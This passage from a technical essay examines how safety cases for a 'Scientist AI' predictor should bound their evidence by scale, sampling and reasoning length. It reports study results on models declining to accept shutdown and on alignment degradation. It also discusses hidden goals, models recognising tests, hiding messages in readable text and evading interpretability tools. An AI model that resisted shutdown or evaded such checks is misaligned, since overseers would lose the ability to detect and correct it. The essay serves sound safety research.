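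They also allow a scaffold to combine the guardrail with an untrusted agent. If the guardrail wrongly approved one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors were independent, an agent that proposed 1,000 harmful actions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

### How far selection can move the output

The standard form of selection is best-of-$n$ sampling: draw $n$ independent outputs, score them all and return the one with the highest score. Let $\pi$ be the original distribution of outputs and $\pi^{(n)}$ the distribution after selection. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

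$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi) \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability, averaged over the selected outputs. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. The true shift can be much smaller than the formula gives, although earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, selection can move it by at most 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

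Selection can have a large effect even though the bound grows slowly. Suppose a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance $p$ of appearing in each sample, and the score ranks it above everything else. The system then returns it whenever it appears in at least one of the $n$ samples, which has probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Samples | Largest possible shift (nats) | Chance of returning the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
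| 1 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.63 |

A researcher testing single samples would almost certainly miss a behaviour that the full system produced most of the time. If the system averaged a million samples instead, the behaviour would get about a millionth of the weight.

Choosing one of $n$ samples can multiply the probability of any output by at most $n$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence, and the extreme case of one of them gives the same limit in logarithmic form, $\ln n$. If a behaviour appears in single samples with probability at most $p$, it appears after selection with probability at most $np$. To use this bound to show that the probability after selection from 1,000 samples is below one in a thousand, a developer would have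 to show that $p$ is below one in a million, which takes about three million samples without the behaviour for 95% confidence.

Testing only at the largest budget can miss a problem, because selection can make a behaviour more common at first and then rarer as the budget grows. Suppose the rare behaviour scores higher than 99% of outputs and lower than the other 1%. Taking the best of 100 samples makes it about 37 times as common as in single samples, because it often beats the other 99. Taking the best of 1,000 makes it about 20 times rarer than in single samples, because there is usually a better output among them. Tests with one sample and with 1,000 could therefore both miss a behaviour that is a problem at 100.

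Selecting at every step of a long argument is more powerful than selecting once at the end. Suppose an argument reaches a harmful conclusion only if each of 20 steps goes a particular way, with a 10% chance at each step. A single sample reaches that conclusion with probability $10^{-20}$, and picking the best of 200 complete arguments raises this to at most $2 \times 10^{-18}$. Picking the best of ten candidates at each step also takes 200 samples, each of a single step. If the score favours the harmful direction every time, each step goes that way with probability 0.65, and the whole argument does so with probability about 0.0002. An Explainer that pruned its arguments as it wrote them would therefore need much closer checking than one that sampled freely.

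### Longer reasoning

No formula predicts how behaviour changes when a network writes more steps before answering, so the evidence is experimental. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one set-up, the researchers asked the models for particular amounts of reasoning. In the other, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

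Researchers looked for tasks on which more reasoning made the answers worse. One was a trivial counting question, such as how many fruits there are in "an apple and an orange", with irrelevant mathematical statements inserted. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned very little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. Longer reasoning might not have caused DeepSeek R1's errors, since a model that is already confused may write more. Claude Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

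In the task closest to a predictor's work, the models estimated students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time had by far the strongest correlation with real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its estimates depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed the problem. A predictor estimating an unprecedented harm would have no examples with known outcomes.

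Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of safety questions. In one, the model chooses whether to accept being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and in 47% with the most reasoning. The acceptance rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly with more reasoning, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71% to 72%. Most of the other safety results were flat or noisy, and with this many combinations of task and model, a few clear trends could arise by chance. The questions also measure only what a model says about shutdown, and Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote that it was unsure whether its stated preference was real.

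Later work found a more consistent effect. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that ALR, a measure of alignment degradation, rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% at a reasoning length of 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, and from 3.1% to 5.4% with extended reasoning in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on ordinary inputs improved as reasoning got longer, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the degradation.

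Such results are hard to use for setting a safe limit on reasoning, partly because developers don't fully control its length. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the length they requested and the length they got. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports the same difficulty and instead measures how much reasoning the models actually used. It tests whether more reasoning reduces cognitive bias, as it should if written reasoning works like careful human deliberation. Its results agree with earlier studies that question this analogy, some of which found that models' explanations left out cues that had changed their answers. Bengio and colleagues rely on a version of the analogy when they compare the Explainer to slow, deliberate thought, although the Explainer would be trained differently from these language models.

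Trends across model sizes also cannot replace tests across reasoning lengths. Gema and colleagues tested models on several older tasks on which larger models do worse, and found that longer reasoning hardly affected performance.

### Computation between readable steps

Longer reasoning is less worrying if people can read it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a sufficiently long sequence of dependent calculations has to pass through the text it writes. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break the network's computation into elementary operations and measure the longest chain of them that doesn't pass through anything readable. Operations that run in parallel don't lengthen the chain. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until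 one total is left.

Their upper bound is 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and $S$ tokens of text:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

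A network with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 5,160 steps. Doubling its width adds 240, or about 5%. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with readable reasoning and a depth above 17,000, and they expect depth to grow slowly as long as developers keep using standard transformers.

Changing the architecture can have a much larger effect. In the table, $T$ is the number of tokens and $T_r$ is the number of reasoning steps. The formulas show how depth grows, omitting constant factors.

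| Architecture | Growth of opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with readable reasoning | $L(\log T + \log d)$ |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden values from token to token | $(L + T)\log d$ |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds hidden values back in place of words | $L\,T_r(\log T + \log d)$ |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $d$ |

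If the 60-layer network took 1,000 latent reasoning steps, its opaque depth would rise from about 5,160 to about 5.2 million. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, multiplies its depth by the number of loops. A developer could therefore greatly increase hidden sequential computation without adding parameters, and a scale range defined only by model size would not reflect the increase.

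The question already matters for commercial models. Sheffield and colleagues note that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They say that the cause is unclear but that greater computational depth could be a significant part of it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

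The Scientist AI scores better on this measure if its Explainer writes in natural language. The opaque depth is then that of one pass through a network, however many statements the Explainer writes, provided the statements count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable only if the network first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, and if training did not send gradients back through the text from later computation. Whether the Explainer met these conditions would depend on how developers trained it.

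A low depth doesn't rule out a hidden goal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that shallow computations can't solve some planning problems, but those results concern how difficulty grows with problem size, and a short plan may need very little depth. The Sokoban network planned with only three layers, although it reused them and carried unreadable memory from one move to the next. Text can also be readable without being informative. Sheffield and colleagues count reasoning as readable even if ordinary training has garbled it, because they want a measure that developers can apply before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

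### Memory and consistency between steps

Bengio and colleagues have two replies to the worry that a predictor could use extra computation to pursue a goal. One is that the predictor is stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query and it can't save anything for the next one. This rules out the last row of the table, where opaque computation could build up indefinitely, and it prevents the predictor from keeping private notes on a plan between queries.

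The restriction doesn't prevent every form of coordination. In the earlier example of a number that moves according to the published forecast, a predictor could steer the number to 5 knowing only the number's current position, because that position already reflected the progress so far. The scaffold can also put earlier statements into a new query, and the Explainer's method depends on this. People can at least read those statements, so the restriction is more useful if someone examines what passes between queries.

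Their other reply is that the predictor assigns a probability to each statement in an explanation, and the training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities. They argue that a chain of reasoning therefore can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion without incurring a penalty.

A simple case supports them but also shows how small each error can be. Suppose a harm requires ten conditions, each with a 90% chance given the previous ones, so its probability is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A predictor that estimated each condition at 80% would report $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. If training weights each step by how often the chain reaches it, and measures error by divergence from the posterior, the total penalty is about 0.24 nats, compared with 0.21 for making the same error directly in the final answer. Spreading an error over many steps therefore doesn't reduce the total penalty. But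 to catch the error, someone reading the explanation would have to notice that ten estimates of 80% should have been 90%.

The penalty also applies only during training. If developers trained the Explainer on chains of ten statements and then allowed chains of a hundred, the predictor would judge statements in contexts the penalty had never covered. Bengio and colleagues expect consistency to generalise, and researchers could test this by comparing answers from short and long chains on problems with a known posterior. None of the small-network comparisons described earlier included this test.

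### From test queries to deployment volumes

Even when the computation per query is fixed, a widely used system does far more computation in total than its developers can run in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour at that volume from a much smaller test. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, since even a tiny probability can be informative when the test may show no failures.

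They then examine how the most dangerous queries get worse as the number of queries grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that for large $n$,

$$-\ln\left(-\ln Q(n)\right) = \alpha \ln n + \beta$$

They fit this line to the ten highest-risk queries in the test and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $e^{-12}$, or about six in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $e^{-9}$, or about one in 8,000. The factor is then 0.75, so the forecast is $e^{-5.06}$, or 0.6%, for the worst query in 100,000 and about 20% for the worst in a billion.

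Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, which are standing instructions for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. A developer would most need a forecast when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, and in those cases the average error was 0.14.

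The forecasts depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, and they note that adversaries may adapt. A network that behaves differently when it detects a test would also violate this assumption.

The method also assumes that the risk keeps rising along the same line beyond the worst queries in the test. Suppose a hidden goal has almost no effect except on one query in ten million, where it nearly always changes the answer. The ten worst queries out of 1,000 would show no sign of it, and the fitted line would not predict the jump in risk. The method is better suited to behaviours that many queries each have a small chance of eliciting than to behaviours with a precise trigger.

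Forecasts also become less reliable the further they extend. The experiments extended them over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six. In the example above, a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.75 would lower the forecast for a billion queries from 20% to 9%, and a factor of 0.7 would raise it to 35%. Ten test queries are too few to determine the factor that precisely.

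A forecast also holds only for the amount of computation per answer that researchers used when they measured the probabilities. In the same example, the worst query in 10,000 has a forecast probability of about 0.1% of producing the behaviour when the system draws one sample. If the system instead drew 1,000 samples and kept the one with the highest score, and the score favoured the behaviour, that query would produce it about 69% of the time. To forecast deployment risk, developers would have to repeat the measurements with the reasoning length, number of samples and selection rule that the deployed system will use.

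## Stating the range of scale a safety argument covers

No developer can test a predictor at every size and sampling budget, so a safety argument has to state where its evidence stops applying. Developers usually present these arguments in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system will be safe enough in its intended setting. Safety cases inform decisions such as whether to build, deploy or license a system.

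### How scale enters a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this predictor has no hidden goal". Evidence might be a test result, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) builds its arguments mainly from decomposition, which breaks a claim into smaller ones, and substitution, which replaces a claim with one that is easier to support. Extrapolating from small models is a substitution, because the developer shows that small predictors have no hidden goals and concludes that a large one has none either. The template records the assumption behind such a step as a side-claim, which here is that the large predictor resembles the small ones in every way that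 matters. Stating the scale range limits how far the developer relies on this assumption. The template also has a place for defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim, such as the possibility that the large predictor recognises the tests.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases originated in safety-critical industries. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers in those industries design a system to precise specifications, so its safety argument stays largely stable until the next design change. AI developers, however, discover many capabilities only after training. If an organisation depends on a supplier's model, the supplier could also change it without notice and invalidate the organisation's safety case.

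Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe a remedy called a "risk case", which Charles Haddon-Cave proposed after the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. A risk case makes reviewers concentrate on how the system could fail, and Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write one to set against the developer's safety case. For a predictor, those experts could look for anything that might change between the largest tested model and the one the developer wants to deploy.

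### An example claim for a predictor

A claim with a scale range might look like this, with invented figures:

> If our checks find nothing, the probability that this predictor has a hidden goal is below 1%. This claim covers predictors that we train with version 2 of our code and at most $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. It applies only if each explanation contains at most 50 statements in version 4 of our statement language and each answer averages over at most 100 sampled explanations. The claim expires after 12 months.

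Suppose the developer trained 20 predictors at each of four levels of computation, up to $10^{23}$ operations, and the checks found nothing in any of the 80. Suppose also that tests with planted goals suggest a miss rate $m$ of at most 20%. Let $a$ be the rate at which the checks raise an alarm, which equals $h(1-m)$ if there are no false alarms. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

$$P(\text{hidden goal} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{a\,m}{(1-a)(1-m)}$$

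Eighty clean results put $a$ below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The probability of a hidden goal is then at most 0.96% if $m = 0.2$, which is just within the claim, and at most 1.6% if $m = 0.3$. The calculation also assumes that $h$ and $m$ are no worse for the new predictor than for the 80 tested ones, although the new predictor may use four times as much computation as the largest of them.

| Limit | What the claim allows | What ends it |
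|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | Random starting weights, a fixed dataset and no reward for the effects of forecasts | A change to the objective, the architecture or how developers choose between saved networks |
| Training computation | Up to $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations | Training beyond the limit, including further training of an approved predictor |
| Hypothesis language | Explanations of up to 50 statements in version 4 | Longer explanations or a new type of statement, such as statements about the predictor itself |
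| Samples per query | An average of up to 100 explanations | More samples, or any selection among them |

Some of these events could invalidate the earlier tests even though they may look harmless. Examples are switching from averaging a hundred explanations to choosing the best of ten, which takes less computation, and running the network's layers repeatedly, which adds no parameters.

New evidence can also invalidate the claim, even if the predictor stays within all four limits. Finding a confirmed hidden goal in another predictor produced by the same procedure would do this, as would a planted-goal test that puts the miss rate above about 21%. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor a system continuously and revoke its certification if evidence invalidates the safety case. They would also require reassessment before a developer extends the deployment period.

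*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests another safeguard, a computable ceiling on how much each piece of evidence can support a claim. A safety case would be unsound if its stated confidence exceeded what the evidence allowed. In the paper's example, a clean result from a check with miss rate $m$ multiplies the odds against a hidden goal by $1/m$, or five if the miss rate is 20%. The paper leaves open how to combine ceilings for different kinds of evidence. Two checks with this miss rate would multiply the odds by 25 if their misses were independent, but only by five if they always missed the same goals.

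The example claim would be only one part of a full safety case. Clymer and colleagues start from the outcomes a developer must prevent, and give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during deployment. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their safety argument both misuse and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The safety case would need separate claims for these, each with its own scale range.

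### Choosing a unit for training scale

Developers can measure scale by counting training operations, but better algorithms get more capability out of each operation. Effective compute adjusts for this. In a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, three times the computation combined with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". The example claim avoids the need for this adjustment by holding the training code constant, but a developer who keeps improving the code would need a new claim for each version.

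Another option is to measure the trained network. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers share their models' perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the next token of text held out from training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's main evaluation set, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once it fell below 0.8.

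Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. If a safety argument had stated its scale range only in perplexity, a developer could have applied evidence about GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

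A Scientist AI developer could use loss on held-out statements instead. The lowest achievable loss would be unknown, because nobody can compute the exact posterior. Pachocki describes a similar problem for text and expects that as perplexity approaches its minimum, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in intelligence. No single unit seems good enough, so the developer should set limits in several units and end the range at whichever limit is reached first.

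### Going beyond the tested models

A developer could justify the fourfold step in the example claim by predicting the larger model's results before training it. Predicting that the check will find nothing is a poor choice, because the prediction would also come true if the check missed a goal. It is more useful to predict the miss rate on planted goals. If that rate was 2%, 4% and 8% at the last three levels of computation, each four times the one before, a simple extrapolation gives 16% at the next level and 32% at the one after. The example claim allows a miss rate of 16% but not 32%, so the developer would have grounds for only one more fourfold step.

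Such a trend could still reverse, as the evaluation-awareness signal did across sizes of Qwen 2.5. Pachocki also says nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Accurate predictions of loss therefore don't show that a developer can predict the abilities a hidden goal would need.

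Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it studied model behaviour and tested its safeguards at smaller scale. Written predictions for the large run would make such a delay more informative, because the run's results could then contradict them.

#### Planted goals

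Clymer and colleagues describe a way to test whether developers can find a hidden tendency that evaluators have planted. The evaluators train one model to misbehave on a narrow set of inputs and another to behave well throughout. The developers must identify the misbehaving model using only inputs on which both behave the same. Developers who guessed would get ten out of ten such tests right about once in 1,000 attempts.

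Researchers could simulate a world in which forecasts influence events, and reward some predictors for steering events towards a chosen outcome. Varying the reward would produce goals of different strengths. Inspectors would then examine these networks, mixed with clean ones, without knowing which were which. Repeating the test at each size would show whether inspectors miss more goals as the networks grow, and whether a goal has to be stronger for them to find it.

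If inspectors find the planted goals in all 14 test networks of one size, they can be 95% confident that they miss that kind of goal less than 20% of the time at that size. If they miss one, they need 22 networks in total to support the same conclusion. Researchers are unlikely to train 14 frontier predictors for this, but they could plant the goals by further training copies of a single predictor. Such goals might be easier to find than ones that developed during the original training. Small analog models could help researchers develop the test, but could not replace measurements at the larger size.

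Clymer and colleagues rate these tests as practical but only moderately strong, because the tests depend on an analogy between planted goals and naturally occurring ones. Clymer and colleagues also suggest checking whether developers can train models to evade interpretability tools. Including such training in the planted-goal test would make the test harder and probably more realistic, since a capable network with a hidden goal might try to evade inspection.

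#### Margins and renewal

A developer could also stay well below the scale at which trouble might begin. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used this kind of margin, letting the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds.

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of a dangerous task or with its component parts. Component parts are less useful for a predictor, because honest forecasting already requires predicting how readers will respond. Deliberately training predictors to steer might give a better estimate. If the first success came at $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the example claim would have a fourfold margin. But if the claim allowed new algorithms and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, newly trained predictors would use up that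 margin in about 15 months. If it rose sixfold each year, the margin would last about nine months and run out before the claim expired. A margin also doesn't protect against a threshold that nobody suspects.

Developers could instead increase scale in fixed steps and renew the argument at each one. Clymer and colleagues compare this to speeding up a person's thinking. The effect of an immediate hundredfold increase would be hard to predict, but a gradual increase would give more reason for confidence if a new safety argument held at each stage.

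Going from $10^{23}$ to about $10^{26}$ operations takes five fourfold steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of introducing a hidden goal that the checks missed, the chance of at least one such goal would be 23%. Repeating a check with the same blind spot would do little to reduce this risk, so each renewal should measure the miss rate again.

### Renewal rules in practice

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for a new assessment. If scale grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the number of months until the trigger is

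$$12 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln g}$$

The table applies this to several assumed growth rates, including two that Anthropic uses as illustrations.

| Assumed growth per year | Total | Months to grow fourfold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation 5× | 5× | 10.3 | 2.2× |
| Computation 3×, efficiency 3× (Anthropic's baseline) | 9× | 7.6 | 3.0× |
| Computation 5×, efficiency 3× | 15× | 6.1 | 3.9× |
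| Computation 5×, efficiency 6× | 30× | 4.9 | 5.5× |
| Double Anthropic's baseline rate of progress | 81× | 3.8 | 9.0× |

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, uses a calendar and the company's judgement instead. Anthropic commits to a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

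At 15- to 30-fold growth a year, reports six months apart would be about as frequent as fourfold reassessments. If progress reached the 81-fold rate, scale could grow ninefold between reports, and whether a new analysis came sooner would depend on what Anthropic considered significant. Using judgement lets Anthropic respond to new abilities that come from better tools or longer reasoning, but readers can't calculate in advance which model will trigger a new analysis, as they could with a fixed multiple. Each Risk Report also covers models that already exist, not the next one.

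The policy also anticipates that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. A safety case for a large predictor should therefore record which AI systems helped produce its evidence. If the predictor itself had estimated the miss rate, the case would be partly circular.

OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that complexity emerges at each new level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds for blocking models. A Scientist AI developer could do the same.

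*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. These reviews depend on how much access a model will have rather than on its size. A later OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes an industry rule closer to a scale range. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other evaluations. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people could monitor the models.

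The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. Such a comparison needs a fixed reference, because small increases in risk can accumulate. If each new model is 5% riskier than the last, the risk doubles in about 15 generations. Lee and colleagues warn that developers often compare AI systems with baselines that nobody formally certified. Hidden goals make comparison especially difficult, because two predictors can have equally clean results when only one is goal-free.

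### Whether a guarantee about training needs a size limit

A defender of the Scientist AI design could argue that a guarantee based on the training procedure doesn't need a size limit. Auditors can inspect the code and logs to confirm that the dataset stayed fixed and that developers never rewarded the predictor for the effects of its forecasts, and this task is much the same for a billion parameters as for a trillion. The theorem of Bengio and colleagues also has no maximum model size. They define safety relative to the posterior that training approximates, so they say that whether good behaviour in training carries over to deployment becomes a question of optimisation, and on this view greater scale should help.

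The opposing position is that the theorem's assumptions about training and the rarity of dangerous predictors are empirical, so a developer can't rely on them outside the tested range. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a safety case relying on an outside theory must show that the theory is appropriate and that the developer has applied it soundly. Auditing the code helps show that the theory was applied soundly, but it can't show that the theorem's constants are small at $10^{26}$ operations.

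Clymer and colleagues similarly consider formal proofs in general to be among the most conservative safety arguments, and expect their weakest point to be whether the assumptions apply to the real world. They rate arguments by practicality, maximum strength and scalability. An argument with "strong" scalability could apply to AI systems that are collectively superhuman, and one with "moderate" scalability could apply to systems that automate at least half of the cognitive work in a major economy, measured by economic value.

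| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Extrapolation from how similar models generalise | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tests with planted behaviour | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Interpretability, to catch dangerous reasoning | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Interpretability, to show a model isn't faking good behaviour | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
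| Formal proof | Weak | Strong | Strong |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from March 2024, and interpretability tools have improved since then. Clymer and colleagues consider interpretability scalable in principle because it accounts for all of a model's computation, but they warn that particular tools might lack the resolution to find dangerous reasoning. The lower of the two interpretability ratings is probably more relevant to hidden goals, because a predictor with one might deliberately behave well during tests. None of the arguments in the table is strong in all three respects.

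The safety case should therefore split the guarantee into two claims. The first is that nobody rewarded the predictor for the effects of its forecasts. This claim needs no size limit, but it no longer applies if the developer changes the code or the way of choosing between networks. The second is that such training rarely produces dangerous predictors. It should be limited to a stated range of model sizes, because nobody has measured the theorem's constants at frontier scale. The conclusion that the predictor is safe depends on both claims, so it needs the same size limit as the second.

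Even so, the evidence loses its value gradually past the limit, since a predictor trained with slightly more than $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations would hardly differ from one just inside it. Suppose each fourfold step had an independent 10% chance of introducing an ability that invalidated the earlier evidence. The chance that the evidence had been invalidated would be 10% after one step, 41% after five and 65% after ten. Nobody knows the real figure, so any limit is partly a judgement about how much unmeasured risk to accept. A developer could justify dropping the limit with a proof that the theorem's bound stays small as predictors grow.
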